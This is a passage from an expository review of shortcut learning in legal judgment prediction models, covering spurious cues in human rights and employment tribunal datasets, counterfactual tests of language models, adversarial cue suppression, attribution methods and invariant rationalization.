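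A new model trained without paragraph numbers scored 82.67, slightly more than the original. The original model had therefore relied heavily on a cue it did not need. But the new model did not necessarily use better evidence, because the texts still contained the word "represented". In models trained without paragraph numbers, many of the most influential words were ones that the decision trees had also found.

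The same limit affects the retraining test for explanations that Hsia and colleagues criticised. Namazov and colleagues applied this test, masking an equal share of the text for each method. The text selected by ISR was harder to replace than the text selected by MaRC, although MaRC had better faithfulness scores.

### Why the labels rewarded these cues

The label audit by Namazov and colleagues helps explain why document type was such a strong clue. Of the 3,549 training cases labelled as non-violations, only 652 were genuine. Another 2,612 were inadmissible and 24 were partly inadmissible. The remaining 261 probably include cases where the Court did find a violation but worded its conclusion in a way that the dataset's keyword search missed. In the test set, 382 of the 1,024 cases with that label were genuine non-violations.

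A model could therefore do well by recognising inadmissible applications, without learning anything about how the Court decides whether a state has violated someone's rights. To build a cleaner dataset, the researchers collected about 390,000 records and kept 89,000 usable documents in English. Their filters left 15,221 cases with a violation and only 1,573 without one. Excluding inadmissible applications should remove the main reason for the link between "represented" and the label.

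This problem cannot explain the topical errors of the 2021 model, though, because that model learned from the applicants' allegations.

### Phrases that give away the outcome

*Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these tests on 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. One judgment can decide several claims, such as unfair dismissal and unpaid wages. The models predicted whether each claim won, lost or had some other result, such as a postponement. Their input was a short description of the claim and a summary of the facts, both extracted by a language model from the finished judgment.

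The tribunal writes its judgment after reaching a decision, so the text can contain hints about the result. The summaries were supposed to leave out the outcome, but some hints remained. At least one of two annotators found a leak in 289 of the 1,128 test claims, about a quarter.

To identify leaking phrases, the researchers asked DeepSeek, a large language model, whether each of the 5,000 most frequent three-word sequences plausibly disclosed the result. They did not tell it the outcomes or how the classifier weighted the phrases. It flagged 200 (4%), including "claimant failed to" and "sought to amend".

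The list is rough. A law professor and a doctoral candidate checked 30 of the phrases and agreed with each other on 73% of them. DeepSeek agreed with the candidate on 67% and with the professor on only 53%. One of the researchers' examples of a leak, "unauthorised deduction from", looks like part of the name of a wage claim, which a worker would know before any hearing.

The researchers then tested the 200 phrases in three ways:

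| Model | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Trained and tested with all 5,000 phrases | 62.27 |
| The same model, with the 200 masked in the test claims | 60.85 |
| A new model trained without the 200 | 61.62 |
| A new model trained on the 200 alone | 56.07 |
| Two human experts | about 51 |

The human experts were doctoral students specialising in employment law, and they had the same descriptions and summaries as the models. A model with only 4% of the phrases scored about five points higher than they did. It had learned from about 32,000 labelled claims which phrases go with which result, so its higher score doesn't show better legal judgment.

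Masking the phrases lowered the score only from 62.27 to 61.62, partly because the annotators noticed no leak in most claims and partly because other phrases contain much of the same information. Watson and colleagues conclude that models can still learn genuine legal signals once the shortcuts are gone. They may be right, but the retrained model could also have found leaks that DeepSeek missed, which seems likely given how rough the list is. The drop is also too small to mean much. If it were a drop in accuracy, it would amount to about seven of the 1,128 claims.

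Deleting the paragraph numbers lowered performance by 30 points, while masking these phrases lowered it by 1.4. A small drop is weak evidence that a model ignores a topic, especially one with a large vocabulary. If researchers deleted "tuberculosis" from the facts of *Kaimova*, for example, the model could still use the mentions of the chest X-ray and the medication.

DeepSeek was less successful at predicting the outcomes itself. It scored 47 without examples, below the human experts, and 54 with five. Unlike the trained classifiers, it had little opportunity to learn which phrases in these summaries go with a win. Even these scores may be too high, because the tribunal's judgments are public and some may have been in DeepSeek's training data.

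### Varying one fact

Deleting words can leave a text that no court would write. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) keeps the text more natural by finding the sentences in a real judgment that state a legally irrelevant fact and replacing the fact with each of several alternatives. The language model receives each version in a separate query, so it can't compare them.

Some edits should change the answer, however. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Changes Matter?*, measure both kinds. If $f(x)$ is a model's answer for a case and $\tau(x)$ is the edited case, then

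$$\text{invariance} = P\big(f(\tau(x)) = f(x)\big) \quad \text{for irrelevant edits}$$

$$\text{change alignment} = P\big(f(\tau(x)) \neq f(x)\big) \quad \text{for material edits}$$

Invariance and change alignment are not very informative on their own. A model that always gives the same answer has perfect invariance but no change alignment, and the scores are reversed for a model that never gives the same answer twice.

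Chen and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on Chinese criminal cases, where it had to name the statutes that applied. Its change alignment was 0.74, but its invariance was only 0.06. The irrelevant edits were designed to mislead the model, so they were a harsher test than ordinary changes of detail. Still, its answers were so unstable that some of the changes counted in the 0.74 might have happened regardless of the edit's content. A system that added a logic program to check whether the facts met each statute's conditions did better on both measures, at 0.84 and 0.26.

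Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, varied a relevant and an irrelevant factor in the same experiment. They gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, a simulated appeal against a war crimes conviction. In earlier research, 31 US federal judges had decided the same appeal. The relevant factor was the precedent, which supported either upholding the conviction or reversing it. The irrelevant factor was the defendant's behavior. He either regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or showed no remorse and ridiculed the tribunal. GPT-4o decided each of the four combinations 25 times.

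GPT-4o upheld the conviction significantly more often when the precedent supported it, but the defendant's character made no significant difference. The precedent had no significant effect on the judges, who were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction when the defendant was unsympathetic. When the defendant was sympathetic and the precedent supported conviction, GPT-4o upheld it every time, while the judges did so about 40% of the time.

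GPT-4o responded to the precedent but not to the defendant's character, so it was not simply insensitive to changes in the case. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, so someone who read only those reasons would have missed its influence. The two defendants also differed in nationality, since one was a Croat and the other a Serb, so it is unclear exactly what the judges responded to. One can also dispute that sympathy is irrelevant, because Posner and Saran accept that a judge might treat remorse as a sign of what the defendant intended.

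Some other language models behaved differently from GPT-4o. In eight further runs with four newer models that could read the full documents, three showed a sympathy effect in the same direction as the judges and one showed the reverse. Differences between the models are a more likely explanation than the one Posner and Saran suggest, which is that GPT-4o may have missed the subtle cues because it received summaries of the longest documents. By their own account, the details about the defendant's character were in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full. The prompt also mattered, because GPT-4o's answers did vary with the defendant's character when it had to assess the conviction as a legal scholar instead of deciding the appeal as a judge.

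### Varying the article

In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) kept the facts of human rights cases the same and changed the article. They asked language models whether the state had violated Article 8, on private and family life, and then asked the same question about Article 3. The models were open-weight (anyone can download them) and much smaller than the leading commercial ones. With 30 cases per model, the verdict changed in 31.0% to 58.6% of cases.

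An unchanged verdict can be correct, since a state can violate both articles or neither. The researchers therefore also tested cases where the Court had found a violation of exactly one of the two, so that the correct verdict always changes. Verdicts changed more often on these cases for only three of the five models. This suggests that the verdicts depended partly on the general character of the facts, whichever article the question was about.

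The most useful part for other experiments is the control, which reworded the question without changing its meaning. Rewording changed 13.8% to 23.3% of the verdicts, and for each model it changed 36% to 46% as many verdicts as swapping the article did. Without this control, one could easily mistake a model's ordinary instability for a response to the law.

The instructions required the models to name the article they had to apply, and they nearly always did. Naming the article was therefore poor evidence that the verdict depended on it.

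### A test for the health cue

None of these experiments tests the health cue that Chalkidis and colleagues suspected in the 2021 model. Researchers could test it with pairs of paragraphs about the same illness, where only one paragraph in each pair describes neglect.

They could start with cases about detained applicants who did not invoke Article 3, and replace an unimportant paragraph in each with one of these four:

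- Illness, treated: "On 3 November the prison doctor diagnosed tuberculosis and prescribed a six-month course of medication. The applicant received every dose."
- Illness, untreated: the same, except that the applicant "received no dose".
- Bedding, supplied: "On 3 November the prison governor inspected the cell and approved a mattress and two blankets. The applicant received every item."
- Bedding, withheld: the same, except that the applicant "received no item".

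The two paragraphs about illness differ by one word, but only the untreated version clearly supports a complaint of medical neglect. The paragraphs about bedding serve as a comparison because they contain no medical language, yet a winter on a bare floor could also support a complaint under Article 3.

For each version, the researchers would record the probability of Article 3 and the model's selection score for the new paragraph. These invented probabilities illustrate two possible results:

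| Version | Model that follows the topic | Model that follows the neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Bedding supplied | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Bedding withheld | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| Illness treated | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Illness untreated | 0.58 | 0.60 |

The effect of the topic is the difference between treated illness and supplied bedding, which is 0.45 for the first model and 0.05 for the second. The effect of neglect is the difference between untreated and treated illness, which is 0.03 for the first model and 0.45 for the second. A real model would probably fall between the two.

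The selection scores matter as much as the probabilities, because the original complaint was about which paragraphs the model selected. They would also help with the problem in *Kaimova*, where information from other paragraphs may have raised the score of paragraph 10. Here the other paragraphs are the same in every version, so any difference in the scores must result from the edit.

A large topic effect would show that the model uses the topic as a reason, even if it predicts well. A lawyer could then reject that reason.

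The experiment would need several precautions:

- The new paragraph should replace one of similar length. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) describes how language models did worse on legal questions after researchers added scenic descriptions with no legal content, so extra text can affect a model whatever it is about.
- The pairs should cover many illnesses and wordings, since a model could react to the word "no" without registering the neglect. A harmless sentence such as "The applicant received no newspaper" would help to check this.
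- Each version should have a paraphrase, to measure how much the output changes when the meaning does not.
- At least two lawyers should confirm which versions support a complaint, without knowing the model's output.
- The researchers should repeat the test on several training runs, since the selections may vary between them.

Such a test would also need far more than 30 cases. When Sadhu and colleagues swapped Article 8 for Article 3, the lowest rate of changed verdicts was 31.0%, with a 95% confidence interval from 13.8% to 48.3%. With 300 cases, the interval would extend about five points either way.

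An even closer pair of paragraphs can test the suspected link between appeals and Article 5. In both, a detainee appeals against his detention on 4 March and a court dismisses the appeal. The court does so on 7 March in one version and on 22 May in the other. The second delay, 79 days, matches the longer of the two that the Court criticised in *K.I. v. Russia*. The language about courts and appeals is identical, so a model that gives both paragraphs the same score is not responding to the delay. It might be unable to work out the interval from the dates, so another pair should state the number of days.

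## Does suppressing the cues bring the choices closer to a lawyer's?

Suppressing the cues helped only slightly when Santosh and colleagues tried it on human rights cases. They used a method they call deconfounding, which trains models to ignore features that a legal expert considered irrelevant. In allegation prediction, this raised agreement with the 2021 expert's choice of paragraphs from 41.5% to 44.8%, while a random ranking scored 36.7%. However, the suppressed features did not include illness, and a topic is much harder to suppress than a single word.

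### Training a model to hide a cue

Santosh and colleagues first deleted the paragraph numbers from the texts. They then targeted three other cues: the respondent state (the one the applicant complained about), the length of the facts, and the words the expert had called spurious. Deleting these would be difficult, since length is not a word and the names of cities and courts also give away the state. Instead, they trained the model to keep the cues out of its internal representation:

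1. A feature extractor turns the facts into a single vector. It packs sentences into chunks of up to 512 tokens, encodes each chunk with LEGAL-BERT and merges the results.
2. A classifier predicts the articles from this vector.
3. Three more classifiers, called discriminators, receive the same vector. One tries to identify the respondent state, another the approximate length of the text, and the third which of the listed words occurred.
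4. Each discriminator learns from its errors in the usual way. The training program also passes the discriminator's gradient back to the feature extractor, but first multiplies it by a negative number. The extractor therefore changes in whatever direction makes the discriminator worse.

The whole objective is

$$\min_{F,\,C}\ \max_{D_1,\dots,D_K}\ \Big[\,L\big(C(F(x)),\,y\big) - \sum_k \lambda_k\, L\big(D_k(F(x)),\,y_k\big)\Big]$$

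where $F$ is the feature extractor, $C$ the main classifier, $D_k$ the discriminator for cue $k$, $y$ the correct articles and $y_k$ the true value of the cue. Each weight $\lambda_k$ sets how strongly training suppresses that cue.

Suppose raising one number in the vector would lower the main classifier's loss at a rate of 0.2 and the state discriminator's loss at a rate of 0.5. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the net benefit of raising the number is $0.2 - 0.05 = 0.15$, so the extractor raises it even though this helps to reveal the state. If $\lambda$ is 1, the net benefit is $0.2 - 0.5 = -0.3$, so the extractor lowers the number, and the main classifier predicts the articles slightly less well. The extractor can therefore keep a cue that is useful enough for predicting the articles.

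The discriminators cover only cues that someone has already named, whereas the attacker in the 2025 training remedy searches for misleading text without a list of cues.

### Scoring paragraphs with integrated gradients

This model does not select a rationale. To rank the paragraphs, Santosh and colleagues used integrated gradients, as the RaVE study did a year later. The method comes from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. It compares the real input $x$ with a neutral baseline $x'$, which for text can be a set of zero vectors. The score of input feature $i$ for a model $f$ is

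$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The integral is the average gradient along the path from the baseline to the real input. The gradient at the real input alone can be misleading. For example, suppose a model's output rises from 0 to 1 as its only input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, even though the input has raised the output. With a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 along half of the path, so the average is 0.5 and the score is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$. A case with dozens of medical words could pose a similar problem if a small change to any one of them no longer affects the prediction. The scores of all the features add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, the total change in the output.

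Santosh and colleagues scored each paragraph by squaring its tokens' scores, adding them up and dividing the sum by the square root of the number of tokens. For allegation prediction, they first set negative scores to zero, because evidence that an applicant did not invoke an article has little legal interest.

Squaring favours paragraphs with a few very influential words. If one word in a 100-token paragraph scores 0.5 and the rest score zero, the paragraph scores $0.25/10 = 0.025$. A paragraph of the same length with 25 words at 0.1 each also scores 0.025, although its word scores add up to five times as much. The ranking may therefore place a paragraph with one strong cue too high compared with a longer description of what happened.

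Sundararajan and colleagues could find no experiment that separates the errors of an attribution method from those of the model it explains. If a lawyer disagrees with a paragraph's high ranking, the error could come from either the method or the model.

### Small gains in agreement

The table gives the average R-precision, in percent, for the four prediction tasks. The p-values compare the last two models.

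| Model | Allegations | Any violation | Articles violated | Articles violated, allegations given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 36.65 | 28.22 | 36.65 | 36.65 |
| Baseline | 39.07 | 29.73 | 40.10 | 41.36 |
| Paragraph numbers removed | 41.47 | 31.53 | 41.93 | 41.86 |
| All cues suppressed | 44.84 | 34.48 | 45.95 | 44.91 |
| p-value | 0.031 | 0.013 | 0.008 | 0.071 |

On a scale where a random ranking scores 0% and full agreement with the expert scores 100%, the baseline scores about 4% in allegation prediction, and the model with all the cues suppressed scores 13%. The latter gains 3.4 points over the model without paragraph numbers. If each case had nine gold paragraphs, that would be one more correct paragraph in about every three cases.

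Scores improved on every task, but three of the four columns use the same 50 cases and the same marks, so their gains don't independently confirm one another. The 2021 expert made those marks for allegations, and Santosh and colleagues assumed they would suit violations too. For the "any violation" task, their own expert marked the cases. On a second set of cases for that task, the gain was similar (41.81 to 44.42) but not statistically significant ($p = 0.164$).

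The p-values also do not account for the randomness of training. Chalkidis and colleagues trained models whose scores on the same 50 cases had standard deviations of 2.3 to 6.7 points over five runs. Random variation between runs could easily explain some of a 3.4-point gain.

In allegation prediction, suppressing only text length was more effective than suppressing only the listed words (43.55 against 43.34). Suppressing only the respondent state gave 42.36.

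Suppression had little effect on accuracy. Compared with the model without paragraph numbers, micro-F1 fell from 77.82 to 77.46 for allegations and from 68.94 to 68.32 for the articles violated. For any violation, macro-F1 fell from 82.67 to 81.53. In the version that is also given the allegations, suppression raised micro-F1 from 77.20 to 78.71. Suppression may have done no harm in this version because the list of allegations enters after the feature extractor, so the classifier still receives the topic even if the extractor has removed it.

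The expert also rated the words that two of the models highlighted in 40 cases, in the version with the allegations given. She saw the highlights in random order and scored them from -2 (worst) to 2 (best). Suppressing all the cues raised the average score for highlighting enough words to support the prediction from 0.150 to 0.550, and the average score for avoiding irrelevant words from 0.475 to 0.625.

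These ratings are encouraging but not very strong evidence. The expert who gave them had also chosen the spurious words, so she may have noticed which model highlighted fewer of them. The model with suppressed cues also tended to highlight longer stretches of text, which could make its highlights seem more sufficient even if they contained no better evidence.

### Why the 2021 scores are not comparable

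The best 2021 model scored 53.6 on the same 50 cases, but this does not show that selecting paragraphs works better than suppressing cues, because the two studies differ in other ways. The 2021 model learned to score paragraphs during training, whereas Santosh and colleagues calculated their scores afterwards from individual words. The 2021 model also predicted 40 articles instead of ten, used a smaller version of LEGAL-BERT and ranked only the paragraphs it had selected. Its score is an average over five training runs. The random scores also differ, at 35.1 and 36.65. To measure what suppression contributes, researchers would have to add it to the 2021 model and change nothing else.

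### When other topical words take over

The decision trees that supplied the word list had already shown how hard it is to remove a topic. In allegation prediction, other words about police misconduct or legal proceedings replaced the deleted ones, so accuracy hardly fell. But accuracy in predicting whether there was any violation fell steeply after the fifth round of deletions.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that twelve medical words each occur in 40% of cases about health care in prison and in 2% of other cases, independently of one another. At least one of the twelve then occurs in 99.8% of the health care cases. If researchers delete nine of them, at least one of the remaining three still occurs in

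$$1 - 0.6^3 \approx 78\%$$

of the health care cases, but in only about 6% of the others. Real words are not independent, so the exact numbers would differ, but a classifier could clearly still recognise the topic from a fraction of its vocabulary.

The expert's list for allegation prediction contains only ten different words: "hearing", "born", "adjourned", "detained", "noted", "alleged", "investigation", "place", "question" and "members". None is about illness, and only "hearing" and "adjourned" are even loosely related to appeals. The improvement in agreement is therefore not evidence that suppressing the health cue would help.

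Adversarial training is more thorough than deletion, because a discriminator can predict that "detained" occurred from words like "cell" and "custody". To prevent this completely, the feature extractor would have to suppress those words too, and the model could then hardly recognise a complaint about detention. Micro-F1 fell by less than half a point, so most of the topical information probably survived.

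Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that adversarial training can fail to remove an unwanted feature even in favourable conditions. In one example, a model predicts people's professions while a discriminator tries to detect gender. The model can reduce the discriminator to guessing and still use gender, because using gender separates the professions by a wider margin. In most of their experiments, adversarial training left about as much of the unwanted feature in the representation as ordinary training did. Their proofs assume a fixed encoder and simple linear layers, so they do not apply directly to the human rights model, but they do show that a discriminator's failure to detect a cue is weak evidence that the cue is gone.

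Lists of single words also miss phrases. In the employment tribunal study, most of the trained classifiers did better on claims whose summaries leaked the result. Watson and colleagues point out that the exception used only single words, so it could not represent a phrase like "judgment for claimant". A neural model can learn such a phrase even if an expert considers each of its words harmless.

A word list can work for a cue with few substitutes, such as "represented" in the 2019 dataset. To suppress a topic, researchers could instead label whole cases as medical or non-medical and train a discriminator to predict that label. This would cover words missing from a list, but it could also suppress more of the legally relevant facts.

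### Remedies without a word list

The method in *Invariant Rationalization*, by Chang and colleagues, doesn't require knowing the cue in advance. It needs training data from several known groups, called environments, across which the cue's link to the label varies while the real reason's link stays the same.

In their beer review example, praise for the smell and praise for the beer overall predict the smell score equally well. Suppose that 60% of reviews in a second environment praise the smell, up from 50% in the first. Praise for the smell still goes with a positive smell score 90% of the time, but praise for the beer overall now does so 92.6% of the time. This change shows that praise for the beer overall is the less reliable reason for the score.

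The method trains two predictors on the selected text, and only one of them is told which environment the text comes from. The generator, which selects the text, minimises

$$L_i + \lambda\,h(L_i - L_e)$$

where $L_i$ is the loss of the predictor without the environment, $L_e$ is the loss of the predictor with it, and $h$ is an increasing function. If knowing the environment improves the prediction, the link between the selected text and the label must vary, and the generator pays a penalty.

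For human rights cases, the respondent state could serve as the environment. Suppose that two states have equally many cases that mention illness, and that applicants invoke Article 3 in 80% of these cases in one state and 40% in the other. Knowing the state then reduces the uncertainty about the label from 0.97 to 0.85 bits, so selecting mentions of illness incurs a penalty. If the share is 60% in both states, selecting them incurs no penalty. The second situation is quite plausible, because sick prisoners in different countries may well complain under the same article.

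Chang and colleagues tested the method on film reviews to which they had added punctuation that correlated with the label, but in the test reviews this correlation was mostly reversed. The standard 2016 design selected the added punctuation in 78.24% of the test reviews and had an accuracy of 72.25%, while their method never selected it and had an accuracy of 87.05%. On beer reviews, with selections of 20 words, the F1 score against human annotations rose from 12.3 to 53.5 for appearance, from 34.3 to 42.6 for aroma and from 21.6 to 48.0 for palate.

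No domain experts checked these selections. One check compared them with annotations of which aspect of the beer each sentence was about. In the other, crowd workers tried to guess the aspect from the selected words. Like the 2016 test on beer reviews, both checks measure only whether the selected text is on topic.

Choosing the environments is difficult. *RORA* (2024), a study of how to evaluate written explanations, shows that creating a second environment by masking the suspected cue in copies of the cases does not force a model to unlearn the cue, because the model can still use it wherever it is present. The second environment has to contain the cue, but the cue must be related to the label differently than in the first. *Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) presents a method that does not need known environments, but it works on graphs, not text.

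A more recent method uses a language model to decide which words matter legally. Liang, Ma and Zhu (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Causal Structure Disambiguation and Factor Extraction for Legal Judgment Prediction*, apply it mainly to similar criminal charges in China, such as fraud and extortion:

1. A program extracts keywords from the cases, and a language model keeps those that relate to the legal elements of the charges.
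2. A statistical algorithm estimates which of these factors cause which others. Where it can't determine the direction, the language model chooses the most plausible one.
3. The researchers estimate each factor's effect on the charge by comparing similar cases with and without it.
4. They train a classifier with an extra loss, $\sum_i (a_i - g_i)^2$, where $a_i$ is the attention weight of word $i$ and $g_i$ is the estimated effect of its factor, rescaled. The classifier therefore learns to pay more attention to factors with larger estimated effects.

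This method needs the set of charges, a legal dictionary, and relevant laws and cases for the language model's prompts, but no expert list of cues. Liang and colleagues measured accuracy on three Chinese and two American datasets, none of them about human rights. On the similar criminal charges, accuracy was 89.31%, compared with 88.81% for the best earlier model. Without the attention loss, it fell to 86.19%. When they replaced factors with random noise, the estimated effects dropped to nearly zero, as they should. But they don't report having lawyers check the words the classifier focused on, so the study gives no evidence of closer agreement with experts.

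The keyword filter would also need changes for human rights cases, because it excludes dates, which are essential to complaints about delay, as well as the names of people and places.

### Would removing illness remove the evidence?

A complaint of medical neglect requires both an illness and a lack of proper care. If a model could not represent illness at all, "he received no treatment" would be very weak evidence of neglect, since a healthy prisoner needs none. Suppressing illness as a cue could therefore make the model worse at finding the paragraphs a lawyer would choose.

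In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) use two probabilities to explain the problem. The probability of necessity is the chance that a label would change if a feature were different. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to a text would produce the label. Both are low for the word "represented", because mentioning a lawyer does not affect whether a state violated anyone's rights. In a case of medical neglect, illness has a high probability of necessity, because there would be no complaint without it. But its probability of sufficiency is low, because adding an illness to the file of a well-treated prisoner would not create a complaint.

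Joshi and colleagues tested both kinds of feature on a task where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. They repeatedly removed information about a feature from the model's representation. Removing an irrelevant "!!" hardly affected accuracy. Removing the overlap in wording between the two sentences, which is often necessary for the answer, caused a large drop on the hardest examples. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) found that earlier removal methods also damaged useful features, and did more damage when those features were more strongly correlated with the unwanted one. A close link between illness and Article 3 would therefore make removal riskier.

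Suppressing a cue that seems irrelevant, such as the state's identity, can also hide relevant facts. Santosh and colleagues note that some patterns of facts, such as prison overcrowding, are specific to particular states. A discriminator could use overcrowding to identify the state. Training would then reward the feature extractor for hiding overcrowding, even though that may be the violation the applicant complains about.

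The objection is therefore strong against erasing illness, but weak against removing paragraph numbers. A lawyer would want the model to consider illness together with the quality of care, so it is better to train it on examples where the illness stays the same and the care differs. Joshi and colleagues found that balancing the data this way generally helps, although a model may still do badly on combinations that are rare in its training data.

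The existing allegation labels are not suited to such training, because applicants who received proper care may also have invoked Article 3. A lawyer would have to label which paragraphs support a complaint, and one reason for using word lists was to avoid that expense. Cheaper sources of legal guidance, such as the Court's citations and the text of the articles, have so far done little to improve agreement with experts.
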